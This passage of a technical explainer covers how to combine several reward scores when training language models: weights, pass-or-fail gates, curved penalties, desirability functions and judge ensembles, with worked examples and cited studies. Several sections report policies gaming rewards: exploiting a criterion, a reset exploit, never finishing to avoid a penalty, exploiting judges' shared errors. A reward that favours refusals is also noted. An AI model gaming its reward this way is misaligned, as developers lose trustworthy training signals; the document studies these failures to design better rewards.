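People can also set the weights directly, by deciding how much of one trait they would give up for another. This is the only approach here that makes the intended trade-off explicit, and it lets someone other than the engineer choose it. It works only if a point on each trait has a fixed meaning. Under GDPO, a weight applies to one standard deviation of the scores for the answers the policy has just sampled. That amount varies with the sample, so nobody can sensibly say how much it should be worth.

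To keep the stated exchange rates, the developer can rescale each trait's scores once, before training, using a fixed set of answers, and then add the weighted scores without rescaling them again in every group. This removes arbitrary differences in scale between reward models and keeps the exchange rate the same for every prompt. Some traits may still have little influence, so the developer should also record each trait's weight times the spread of its scores during training.

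Developers still have to measure each trait after training, because they can't predict the model's behavior from the stated weights. Liu and colleagues, for example, halved the weight on length with almost no effect. People may also disagree about the right weights, and averaging their numbers can produce a compromise that none of them would accept.

A good way to check weights is to show people pairs of answers that the index scores equally. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.4, safety has a weight of 0.2, and helpfulness is the same in both answers. An answer with 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for safety then scores the same as one with 0.7 for accuracy and 0.9 for safety. Many people might accept that trade. But an answer with 0.9 for accuracy and 0.1 for safety also scores the same as one with 0.5 for accuracy and 0.9 for safety. If people accept the first trade but reject the second because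 a safety score of 0.1 is unacceptable at any level of accuracy, the index needs a minimum safety score rather than a different weight.

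## How do pass-or-fail thresholds work in a reward?

A weight can rule out unsafe answers only if it is so large that it distorts the choice among safe ones. A gate leaves the weights alone and multiplies the index by a pass mark for each condition:

reward = g1 × g2 × ... × gm × (w1·s1 + w2·s2 + ... + wn·sn)

Each gate g is 1 if the answer meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't, so a single failure makes the whole reward 0. With a safety gate at 0.5, the toothache answers A, B and C get rewards of 0, 0.72 and 0.68.

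### How low should a failing answer score?

The developer could give a failing answer a reward other than zero. The table shows the group-relative rewards for the three toothache answers when A, which fails, receives different rewards.

| Reward for A | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.39 | +0.91 | +0.49 |
| 0 | −1.41 | +0.77 | +0.65 |
| −1 | −1.41 | +0.73 | +0.68 |

A harsher penalty barely increases the pressure against A, because dividing by the spread limits a lone failure in a group of three to −1.41. But it shrinks the gap between B and C from 0.42 to 0.05, so the policy learns less about which safe answer is better. The failing reward should therefore be only a little below the worst passing one. In this example, an answer can pass with a total of 0.1, so a failing reward of 0.5 would place some unsafe answers above safe ones.

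A reward of zero for failing the gate is too high if the total can be negative, as it can when a rubric subtracts points for mistakes. An answer that passes the gate with a total of −0.2 then ranks below one that fails.

A fixed penalty can have the same problem. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained agents, models that act by calling tools such as file managers. A run that hits the token limit before finishing scores −0.5. A finished run gets a rubric score between −1 and 1, minus 0.6 if it leaves out its reasoning. A finished run that includes its reasoning and meets a quarter of its weighted criteria therefore also scores −0.5, and an agent that would meet fewer than that scores higher by never finishing.

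RUBAS also has strict criteria, but breaking one penalises only the trait it belongs to, so high scores on other traits can make up for it. On harmful requests, safe tool use has a weight of 3, safe tool inputs 0.5 and a safe final response 2.5. Suppose an agent calls a forbidden tool, gets the lowest score, −1, for tool use, and earns full marks on the other two. Its total is (−3 + 0.5 + 2.5)/6, or zero, which is higher than the score for an unfinished run.

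### Ranking the answers that fail

A plain gate gives zero to an answer that recommends twice the safe dose and to one that recommends twenty times that dose, so the reward doesn't show which came closer to passing. As with all-or-nothing criteria, the policy learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails. This happens most often on the prompts where the policy most needs correcting. If it passes a prompt only 2% of the time, every answer fails in 85% of groups of eight.

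Zoltán Gábor, Zsolt Kalmár and Csaba Szepesvári proposed a way to keep failing answers in order in 1998, and Peter Vamplew and colleagues later developed it under the name thresholded lexicographic ordering. The developer ranks the traits by priority and gives each one except the last a threshold, T. The method then compares answers on

min(s1, T1), then min(s2, T2), and so on, ending with sn.

The first trait on which these capped scores differ decides which answer is better. Suppose safety comes first with a threshold of 0.5, accuracy second with a threshold of 0.6, and helpfulness last. A loses on safety. B and C tie at 0.5 on safety and 0.6 on accuracy, so B wins on helpfulness. A fourth answer with a safety score of 0.4 would rank below C but above A, whereas a plain gate would give both it and A zero. Each threshold also acts as a maximum, since safety above 0.5 earns nothing extra.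 Without that cap, the vague answer C would beat B on safety.

Strict priority makes small differences decisive. A useless answer with a safety score of 0.41 beats an excellent one with 0.40, even if the judge's scores are not nearly that precise. The method also produces an order, while the training algorithm needs a number. A simple conversion gives passing answers their index and failing answers their safety score minus one. A then gets −0.9, and every failing answer stays below every passing one. (A smooth penalty can also rank failing answers, without a jump at the threshold.)

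Meta's Llama 2 chat models, released in 2023, used a reward that resembles this ordering:

reward = safety score, if the prompt is tagged as risky or the safety score is below 0.15
reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

An unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.14 therefore gets a higher reward than one with 0.02. But the formula doesn't keep all failing answers below all passing ones. On an untagged prompt, a safe but useless answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets a lower reward than an unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.12. On tagged prompts, helpfulness doesn't count, which favours refusals. Meta reported that the 0.15 threshold caught 55% of the unsafe answers in its safety test set and that 89% of the answers it caught were unsafe. The 45% of unsafe answers it missed would have received their full helpfulness score on an untagged prompt.

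*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* applies two gates to models that answer questions about images:

reward = content mask × format mask × weighted sum

The content mask is zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score below 1. The format mask is zero if the answer repeats itself endlessly or mixes languages.

The content mask uses scores that have already been rescaled within the group, which can change who passes. Suppose the rescaling threshold is 0.5 and three answers score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 on an essential criterion. Rescaling turns these into 0, 0.17 and 0.5, so the best of three failing answers passes. This gives the policy something to learn from, and it makes sense for a criterion such as copying text from an image, where 0.4 means the answer is partly right. For a safety criterion, it would reward the least dangerous of three dangerous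 answers. Rescaling can also fail an acceptable answer. If the scores are 0.4, 0.68 and 1, the 0.68 becomes 0.47 and fails.

### Do vetoes beat a weighted sum?

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* doesn't compare its masked reward with the same weighted sum without masks. Its full method beat training on final-answer correctness by 0.8 to 1.7 points, averaged over 15 benchmarks, but the extra criteria rather than the masks could account for all of that gain.

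Loye and colleagues don't test their fixed penalty against an ungated sum either, but they include a reward made only of pass-or-fail checks. On a harmful request, for example, an agent earns 1 if it finishes, refuses and calls no tools, and 0 otherwise. This reward cut the average risk score of Qwen3-8B from 52.7% to 24.2%, while RUBAS cut it to 15.9%. With the larger Qwen3-14B, the results were closer, at 26.4% and 24.8%. On a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, training with the pass-or-fail reward failed in all three attempts, and the model's score on a test of tool use fell from 68.4% to zero. Gates probably work better when combined with a graded score, but the two rewards also use different criteria, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gating.

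The most direct test comes from Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*. Their reward starts as the share of criteria that an answer meets. During training, a judge compares the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a reference answer written by GPT-4.1. If the judge finds that the policy is exploiting a criterion, it rewrites the criterion or adds a veto:

reward = share of criteria met × v1 × v2 × ...

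Each v is 0 if the answer breaks that veto and 1 otherwise. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the criterion required only a script, and the model wrote Python code. The judge added a veto requiring a broadcast script.

To test the vetoes, Li and colleagues switched off the part of CARE that adds ordinary quality criteria, then trained Qwen2.5-7B with the new constraints either as vetoes or as part of a weighted average. The table shows scores on three tests of open-ended requests and instruction following, where higher is better.

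| Training reward | Arena-Hard | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original criteria only | 2.0 | 81.2 | 62.8 |
| New constraints, averaged | 3.4 | 80.8 | 63.4 |
| New constraints as vetoes | 5.3 | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| Vetoes added without reference answers | 4.4 | 77.4 | 59.3 |

The vetoes beat averaging on all three tests, but only by one or two points. Each row appears to come from a single training run, so the evidence is encouraging but weak.

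The last row shows what can happen when the vetoes are wrong. People agreed with the judge's decisions about exploitation only 67.1% of the time without reference answers, compared with 99.1% when reference answers were used. The model trained without them did worse on InfoBench and FollowBench than one trained on the original criteria alone. Li and colleagues warn that a veto amplifies the effect of a badly specified constraint.

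### Judge errors multiply

Even well-specified gates sometimes fail good answers. If an answer must pass ten gates and each wrongly fails 5% of good answers, independently of the others, only about 60% of good answers pass all ten (0.95¹⁰). In a group of eight good answers, about three would score zero, and training would wrongly make them less likely. For 95% of good answers to pass all ten gates, each gate could wrongly fail only about 0.5% of them.

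Errors in judging criteria tend to fall on the same answers. The reward model in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* judged 95.0% of individual criteria correctly, but it got every criterion right for only 87.3% of answers, which had 3.15 criteria each on average. Independent errors would have given about 85%. The overlap helps a little, but the error rate still more than doubled, from 5.0% of individual criteria to 12.7% of answers.

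A gate's fail decisions also become less reliable as the policy improves. Suppose a judge catches 95% of unsafe answers and wrongly fails 5% of safe ones. If 20% of the policy's answers are unsafe, 17% of the answers that fail are safe. If only 1% are unsafe, 84% of the answers that fail are safe. The 89% figure for Llama 2 also depends on how many unsafe answers the test set contained.

Adding gates for other traits does little to stop dangerous answers from passing by mistake, because an answer with a dangerous dose only has to get past the gate that checks doses. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, the reward model gave undeserved credit 18.0% of the time to answers that researchers wrote to fool it. A second gate on the same trait would catch some of these answers, but it would also fail more good ones.

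### Gates between criteria

Some gates cancel only the part of the reward that depends on a failed condition. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical answer that should explain that a potassium level of 3.9 is normal and conclude that low potassium probably isn't causing the symptoms. The conclusion makes little sense without the explanation, but a weighted sum rewards it anyway. If the explanation fails, hard gating cancels the credit for the conclusion and leaves the rest of the reward unchanged.

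Their method, GEAR, replaces this yes-or-no decision with a probability. For a criterion with one prerequisite, it calculates

adjusted score = judge's score × (q + (1 − q) × λ),

where q is the estimated probability that the prerequisite holds and λ is the share of credit the criterion keeps if it doesn't. A criterion with several prerequisites gets one such factor for each. The value of λ is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the criterion doesn't apply at all without the other. Before training, a language model reads each prompt and its rubric and draws a graph of which criteria depend on which. GEAR works through the graph in order, so doubt about one criterion carries over to everything that depends on it, and then adds up the weighted results.

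Suppose the judge scores the conclusion 0.9, and the explanation is a strong prerequisite for it. If the explanation's score rises from 0.49 to 0.51, a hard gate at 0.5 raises the credit for the conclusion from 0 to 0.9. GEAR raises that credit only from 0.53 to 0.55, so a small error by the judge has a small effect.

Lv and colleagues trained two models with each method and tested them on medical conversations, writing and legal cases. The table shows scores averaged over three training runs.

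| Model | Weighted sum | Hard gating | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

The differences are several times larger than the variation between runs, and the models ranked in the same order when other judges scored them. In a blind comparison, people preferred GEAR's answer to the weighted sum's in 72.9% of non-tied pairs. However, they judged how well the answers fit the rubric, not whether they were medically or legally correct.

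Hard gating may have done worse partly because this version removed so much credit. When the judge thought an answer met both criteria in a linked pair, hard gating kept only 19% of the dependent criterion's credit, and GEAR kept only 27%. A gate at 0.5 on that pair alone would have kept all of it, so hard gating's losses must come from other prerequisites or a stricter rule. On cases that people had labelled, GEAR kept 65% and hard gating kept 23%. The result therefore seems to be stronger evidence against long chains of gates than against a single well-chosen gate.

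Turning probabilities into yes-or-no decisions probably did some harm too. When the researchers made GEAR so strict that failing a strong prerequisite cancelled nearly all the credit that depended on it, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 68.0, four points more than with hard gating.

Developers can get much of the benefit without a graph. Lv and colleagues also tried writing each condition into the text of the criterion that depends on it and using an ordinary weighted sum. This raised the average score across both models from 66.5 to 70.2, more than half of the way to GEAR's 73.3.

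GEAR doesn't replace a safety veto, because an unsafe answer still earns credit for criteria that don't depend on safety. If a developer made every other criterion depend on safety and set λ to 0, the whole reward would be proportional to the probability that the answer is safe. But an otherwise perfect answer with a 30% chance of being safe would still earn 0.30, more than a certainly safe answer with an index of 0.25.

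### When is a hard gate worth its cost?

A hard gate makes sense when a failure is unacceptable whatever the other scores and a program or a reliable judge can detect it. A recommended dose above the label's maximum meets both conditions. A missing detail is rarely serious enough to justify a gate. Shan and Shao note that brittle gates tend to become simpler in systems that revise their own rubrics, which is consistent with using only a few gates.

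The policy should also pass the gate reasonably often before the developer switches the gate on. If a quarter of its answers pass, only 10% of groups of eight will have no passing answer. If far fewer pass, it is better to start with a reward that ranks failing answers.

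## How can a reward be curved around a minimum or a maximum?

A curved reward changes gradually around a threshold, whereas a gate makes the reward jump there. With a curve, an answer that fails a minimum earns more as it gets closer to passing. A curve can also make gains above a maximum add less to the reward, or reduce it.

### Penalties, caps and target bands

For a score s, the simplest shapes are

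penalty below a minimum m: −k × max(0, m − s)
cap at a maximum M: min(s, M)
target band from L to U: −k × max(0, L − s, s − U)

where k sets how steeply the penalty grows. The developer adds the penalty or the band to the index, while the capped score replaces the original one.

A penalty suits a trait such as safety, where low scores do serious harm. A cap suits a trait such as politeness, where extra politeness is harmless but not worth rewarding. A band suits length and caution, because too much or too little of either makes an answer worse. An answer about painkillers with no warnings is dangerous, but one that only sends the person to a pharmacist doesn't help when pharmacies are closed. The right band for length also depends on the prompt, since a recipe needs more words than the answer to a yes-or-no question.

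In the toothache example, answer A is 0.4 below the safety minimum of 0.5. Its index is 0.78, so any k above 0.15 puts it behind B, and any k above 0.25 also puts it behind C. A near miss needs a much larger k. An answer with perfect accuracy and helpfulness but a safety score of 0.45 has an index of 0.89, and it falls behind B only if k exceeds 3.4. This leniency is an advantage if the judge can't reliably tell 0.45 from 0.5, but if 0.5 marks the largest safe dose, the developer needs a gate.

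### Desirability functions

Industrial engineers have long used curves like these to design products with several required properties. E. C. Harrington introduced desirability functions in 1965, and George Derringer and Ronald Suich published the most widely used version in 1980. Each trait gets a lower limit L, a target T and an upper limit U, and its score becomes a desirability d between 0 and 1:

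d = ((s − L) / (T − L))^a, if s is between L and T
d = ((U − s) / (U − T))^b, if s is between T and U
d = 0, if s is outside the limits

Suppose an answer should have about 150 words, with limits of 50 and 400. If both exponents are 1, answers of 100 and 275 words each get a score of 0.5. If both exponents are 2, the scores fall to 0.25, so an answer has to be closer to the target to get the same score. For a trait with no upper limit, d stays at 1 above the target.

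The overall desirability is a geometric mean. The original version gives every trait equal weight, and later versions allow unequal weights that add up to one:

D = d1^w1 × d2^w2 × ... × dn^wn

If any trait falls outside its limits, D is zero, so this version contains a gate and scores all failing answers the same. Harrington's curves never quite reach zero. His two-sided curve gives about 0.37 at each limit and keeps falling beyond it, so a worse failure still scores lower.

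Applying the weighted geometric mean to the raw toothache scores, without any limits, gives A 0.60, B 0.72 and C 0.66. This moves A, the dangerous answer, from first place to last. But the mean can't replace a minimum, because an answer with perfect accuracy and helpfulness would still beat B with any safety score above 0.19. With a lower limit of 0.5 on safety, such an answer would get a total of zero if its safety score were below 0.5.

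### The Inada transformation

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues took their curve from economics. The Inada conditions describe someone who always wants more of a good, such as bread, but values each extra piece less. With unlimited bread, another piece is worth nothing, and as the supply approaches zero, the value of another piece grows without limit. Their Inada Reward Transformation, published in January 2025, applies a similar shape to a reward r:

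IRT(r) = U(r − τ + 1), if r is above τ
IRT(r) = β × (r − τ), if r is τ or below

U(c) = (c^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ), or ln(c) when γ = 1

Here τ is the threshold, β is the slope below it, and γ controls how quickly gains above it lose value. With τ = 0, β = 2 and γ = 1, scores of −1, 1 and 3 become −2, 0.69 and 1.39. Setting γ to 0 makes the part above the threshold a straight line, and setting it to 2 keeps the transformed reward from exceeding 1.

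The slope below the threshold is always β, so the transformation doesn't satisfy the Inada condition for very low values. A very harmful answer loses two points per unit of harm, just like a slightly harmful one, and other traits can still make up the loss. How easily they can do so depends mostly on the upper part of the curve. For example, a harmlessness score of −3 becomes −6. An untransformed helpfulness score of 6 would cancel that loss, but if helpfulness goes through the same transformation, its original score would have to be about 402.

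Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2B, a small language model they used both as the policy and as the starting point for two reward models. They transformed only the harmlessness reward, added the ordinary helpfulness reward, and compared the result with training on the plain sum of the two rewards. A larger Gemma model graded the answers. The table includes two variants that each remove part of the curve. Win rates exclude ties.

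| Setting | Harmlessness win rate | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness win rate | Helpfulness ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2, γ = 1 (chosen) | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
| β = 1, γ = 1 (no extra penalty) | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |
| β = 2, γ = 0 (no flattening) | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |

Counting ties, the chosen model was more harmless in about 34% of comparisons and less harmless in 11%. Removing the flattening made little difference overall. Removing the extra penalty made the model evade questions, which is strange because removing it reduces the reward for harmlessness.

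Chance differences between training runs could explain both this result and the main one. When β = 1 and γ = 0, the transformation only adds a constant to every answer's reward, which might disturb early training but doesn't change which answers the reward favours. Yet when the researchers applied these settings to the helpfulness reward with τ = −3, the model won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons and 52% of the helpfulness ones, the same as the chosen model. With τ = −5, it won 47% of the harmlessness comparisons and 57% of the helpfulness ones.

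The researchers also chose the best of 24 settings. Testing that setting on new prompts guards against a lucky set of prompts but not a lucky training run. No run transformed both rewards, though doing so would limit compensation most. The formula is reasonable, but this experiment gives little evidence that it works better than a plain sum.

### Measuring from a reference answer

An earlier method sets the threshold separately for each prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace each reward with

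u = ln σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)),

where y_ref is a reference answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, u is the logarithm of the probability that a rater would prefer the answer to the reference. An answer that scores 5 points below the reference gets −5.01, one that matches it gets −0.69, and one that scores 5 points above it gets −0.007. The curve is therefore nearly straight below the reference and nearly flat above it.

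The raw reward has no such limit. Suppose raters would prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With a KL penalty of strength 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about ten. Training on the transformed reward multiplies it by only 1.01, which seems right for a difference that few people would notice.

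Adding the transformed rewards is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the total measures the chance that an answer beats the reference on every trait. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while another has a 99% chance on one trait and a 45% chance on the other. Their raw rewards have the same sum, but their probabilities multiply to 0.81 and 0.45, so the balanced answer gets the higher transformed total.

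This calculation assumes that, for a given answer, judgments of one trait are independent of judgments of another. A halo effect violates that assumption.

The ceiling also limits how much one trait can make up for another. With two traits, an answer that matches both references gets −1.39. An answer whose harmlessness is more than 1.1 points below the reference (a 25% chance of being preferred) can't score above that, however helpful it is.

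Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model on the transformed sum and on weighted sums of the raw rewards. The reference for harmlessness was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". The reference for helpfulness was an estimated high score among the starting model's own answers to each prompt. They measured how often the trained model beat the starting model's typical answer on both traits. The transformed sum did better than the best of nine weightings of the raw rewards.

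It also did better when they sampled up to 191 answers and kept the one with the highest total. This test doesn't change the policy, and the answers stay fairly close to the starting model's, so the gain probably came from favouring balanced answers and not only from preventing over-optimisation.

The method seems to need both the curve and a reference score for each prompt. Subtracting the reference score without the curve made no difference, as expected, because it shifts all scores for a prompt by the same amount. Using the curve with a fixed reference score of zero made the model worse. Comparison-based scores have no fixed zero, so a reference of zero can be far too strict for one prompt and far too lenient for another.

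The references also replace weights. Lowering the reference for helpfulness flattens that reward sooner, which shifts training towards harmlessness. A reference answer is easier to explain to a non-engineer than a weight of 0.6, since people can read the answer and decide whether it is good enough.

### Soft maximin

Maximin is the rule of choosing whatever makes the lowest score as high as possible. It ignores every other score, so researchers have tried softer versions. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, apply a curve to each trait and add up the results. Their main curve, SFELLA, is

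ln(s + 1), if s is above 0
1 − e^(−s), if s is 0 or below.

Above zero, this is the same as the Inada transformation with τ = 0 and γ = 1. Below zero, losses grow exponentially, so a score of −3 becomes −19.1, compared with −6 under the Inada transformation with β = 2.

The tests of SFELLA used simulated agents in small grid worlds. The agents learned from one reward for finishing a task quickly and another for avoiding side effects, such as leaving a door open or dropping a bottle. The table shows a separate performance score, averaged over the learning period. The thresholded method prioritizes avoiding side effects up to a set level.

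| Task | Weighted sum | Thresholded priority | SFELLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying breakable bottles | 1.48 | 1.81 | 6.54 |
| Carrying unbreakable bottles | 28.76 | 27.09 | 27.99 |
| Going through doors | −0.47 | 3.87 | 4.38 |
| Pushing a box | −14.97 | 10.76 | −10.29 |

SFELLA did best on two tasks but failed at pushing the box. When Smith and colleagues multiplied the side-effect reward by 10, SFELLA's score on the box task rose to 10.92. Multiplying that reward by 100 reduced its score on the breakable bottles task from 6.54 to −3.49. The curve doesn't need an explicit threshold, but it does need a suitable reward scale, which can be just as hard to choose.

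"Soft maximin" can also mean an average that gives the lowest scores the most weight. Williams tested a version that weights each score R in proportion to e^(−R/T), where a smaller T brings the average closer to the minimum. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) also describes a smooth version of the minimum.

Under Williams's formula, improving one trait can lower the total. If T is 1 and two traits score 0 and 1, the total is 0.27. If the better trait improves to 3, the total falls to 0.14, because the zero now gets more of the weight. Training could therefore make a good trait worse to earn more reward. With a sum of rising curves, such as SFELLA, improving a trait always raises the total.

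### Homeostatic goals

Animals need enough water and warmth, but not as much as possible. A homeostatic objective similarly has a set-point and penalizes deviation in either direction. In *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2024) argue that AI safety research has neglected such objectives, and they provide benchmarks for testing them.

A common choice is a squared penalty, −k × (s − target)². If an answer should have 150 words, one with 250 words loses four times as much as one with 200. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) gives a general formula for penalties on the distance from a target, and a one-sided version that penalises only shortfalls.

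The penalty must apply to the trait's level, not to its latest change. Smith and colleagues tried a squared penalty for side effects in their grid worlds, but the environments scored each change, with −1 for opening a door and +1 for closing it. Squaring removes the sign, so the agent lost as much reward for repairing a side effect as for causing one.

Homeostatic rewards have attracted interest partly because an agent can earn only a limited amount from them. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether this limit prevents exploitation. A simulated agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also had needs that grew over time, which it could relieve by seeing new places, picking up objects and opening doors. The agent earned one reward for finishing the task and another for reducing its needs. The reward for reducing needs could never total more than 0.75 in one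 attempt.

Metoyer then added an action that reset the needs to zero. The agent learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without the reset. The limit on the reward worked as intended, since finishing the task was worth more than 0.75 in all 200 layouts Metoyer checked. The best policy would have used the reset once or twice and then finished the task. But the agents' behaviour stayed close to random, so they didn't learn to finish, which was the more valuable part. A penalty of 0.1 for each reset solved the problem in every run.

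These are small grid worlds, and a chatbot has no button that resets its length penalty. The result still shows that limiting the reward from an exploit doesn't guarantee that training will lead to better behavior.

### From the sum to the minimum

The weighted p-norm covers the range between a weighted sum and a strict minimum with one setting, p:

(w1·s1^p + w2·s2^p + ... + wn·sn^p)^(1/p), with p no greater than 1

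The scores can't be negative and the weights add up to one. The table shows the toothache answers for several values of p. At p = 0, the formula is defined as its limit, the weighted geometric mean.

| p | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weighted sum) | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| −1 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| −∞ (minimum) | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

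B's total hardly changes because its scores are similar to each other, while A's drops sharply. At p = 0.5, a trait's influence grows without limit as its score approaches zero, as the Inada conditions require. Even so, if A's safety score were exactly zero, A's total would still be 0.61. A single zero reduces the whole total to zero only when p is zero or negative.

Xiong and Singh apply the p-norm to a policy's average scores and turn the problem into a series of weighted sums, which are easier to optimise. But averaging first can hide bad answers. In the earlier example with a helpful, a safe and a balanced answer, a policy that alternates between the helpful and safe answers averages 0.5 on each trait. The geometric mean of those averages is also 0.5, which beats the balanced answer's 0.45. If the geometric mean is instead calculated for each answer separately, the helpful and safe answers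 both get zero and the balanced answer wins, which no set of weights could achieve.

### Very low scores, very high scores and changes of scale

The curves differ most at the extremes. In the last column of the table, the developer doubles one trait's scores but leaves the other settings unchanged.

| Curve | Far below the minimum | Far above the target | After doubling one trait's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
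| Desirability with limits | Total is zero | Flat, or zero past an upper limit | Limits are in the wrong place |
| Inada (β = 2, γ = 1) | Loses 2 per point | Rises ever more slowly | Threshold moves unless it is zero |
| Log-sigmoid | Loses about 1 per point | Almost flat | Bends more sharply at the reference |
| SFELLA | Losses grow exponentially | Rises ever more slowly | Large losses explode |
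| Squared distance from a set-point | Losses grow with the square | Same loss as below | Set-point is in the wrong place |
| Geometric mean of raw scores | Total approaches zero | Rises ever more slowly | Ranking stays the same |
| Minimum | Equals the lowest score | No effect | A different trait may be lowest |

Very steep losses can cause problems in group-relative training. Under SFELLA, doubling a score from −3 to −6 lowers its value from −19 to −402. When one answer in a group has a loss that large, the policy learns little about which of the other answers is best, as also happens with a harsh penalty for failing a gate.

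A curve can also have almost no effect if the scores vary as little as ArmoRM's. Just above its threshold, the Inada transformation with γ = 1 turns a gain of 0.1 into 0.095, so it is nearly a straight line there. The same settings would strongly flatten Skywork's rewards, since a score 10 points above the threshold becomes 2.4.

The geometric mean avoids this problem when a developer multiplies a trait's scores by a constant, but not when the developer adds one. Developers may want to add a constant because reward models often produce negative scores, which the geometric mean can't use. Adding 1 to every toothache score changes the totals to 1.74 for A, 1.72 for B and 1.67 for C, which puts the dangerous answer back in first place. The log-sigmoid method avoids the problem for addition but not for multiplication, because subtracting the reference score cancels any added constant.

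## What happens to the index when each trait is measured by a proxy?

Gates and curves act on scores, and each score is only a proxy for a trait. If a judge gives a dangerous answer 0.9 for safety, the answer passes any reasonable minimum. Training favours high scores whether they come from real quality or from the judge's errors.

### How much of a high score is real?

The simplest model treats the error as random noise:

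proxy score = true value + error

Suppose that across the starting model's answers, the true value and the error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An answer that scores 2 then has an expected true value of 1, and the other point is luck. In general, the expected true value is r times the score, where

r = variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of error).

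Here r is 0.5. It does the same job as heritability in breeding.

A proxy minimum of 2 therefore doesn't ensure a true value of 2. About 8% of the starting model's answers pass, but their average true value is only 1.32, and just 18% of them reach 2. The minimum has to be 4 before an answer scoring exactly at the minimum has an expected true value of 2, and half of the answers with that score still fall short. For 95% confidence that an answer at the minimum has a true value of at least 2, the minimum has to be about 6.3, which roughly four answers in a million reach. If the standard deviation of the error were halved, a minimum of 3.4 would give the same confidence, and about one answer in 900 would pass.

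Many safety minimums are below the average, where the correction lowers the minimum instead of raising it. An answer that scores −2 has an expected true value of −1, so a developer who accepts an expected value of −1 could set the minimum score at −2. But a developer who wants 95% confidence that each answer's true value is above −1 would need a minimum score of 0.3, which rejects 59% of answers.

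### Noisy traits in an index

Selecting answers by an index favours the noisiest scores. Suppose accuracy and safety are independent and each has a true standard deviation of 1, but the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for accuracy and 2 for safety. The table shows the expected values for answers whose index is two standard deviations above average.

| Weights (accuracy, safety) | Accuracy score | True accuracy | Safety score | True safety | True total |
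|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

With equal weights, safety seems to improve four times as much as accuracy, but the real gains are the same. The second row uses the breeders' correction, which gives less weight to noisy measurements. The correction raises the true total by 25% but halves the gain in safety. To protect safety, the developer needs a better safety proxy.

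### Averaging several judges

A developer can reduce error by scoring a trait with several judges or reward models and averaging the results. Researchers call such a group an ensemble. With n equally noisy judges whose errors all have a correlation of ρ with one another, the share of the error variance that remains is

(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

Averaging the scores of ten judges with independent errors reduces the error variance to 10% of a single judge's. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, the average still has 37% of that variance, and adding more judges can't bring it below 30%. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives the same kind of limit on the accuracy of combined models.

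Shared errors distort the index even more when one judge scores many traits. Suppose an index averages ten independent traits, each with r = 0.5, and the judge's errors on them have a correlation of 0.3 because it scores long answers too high. The true values partly cancel in the average, but the shared error doesn't. Only 21% of a high index reflects the true traits, compared with 50% of a high score on a single trait.

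Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and used a much larger reward model in place of human judgment. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. When they picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles beat single reward models by up to about 30%, or about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With the wrong labels, quality still eventually fell when they used the mean, but not when they used either of the other two rules.

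In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) to prevent a decline. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, and that stronger penalty noticeably reduced performance.

Taking the lowest of several judges' scores also makes a minimum chosen for one judge too strict. If five judges have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, their lowest score is on average 1.16 below the true value.

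*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles worked better when their members differed from pretraining onwards than when they differed only in the final stage. Even so, the members shared some errors, which the policy learned to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the judgments of four language models, including the one in training. In long runs, the average reward kept rising while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell. Averaging can't remove an error that every judge makes about the same answer, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains.

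### When more reward makes answers worse

Under the noise model, training raises the true value by less than the scores suggest, but the expected true value never falls as the score rises. In real training, however, over-optimisation can lower true quality while the proxy score keeps rising. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

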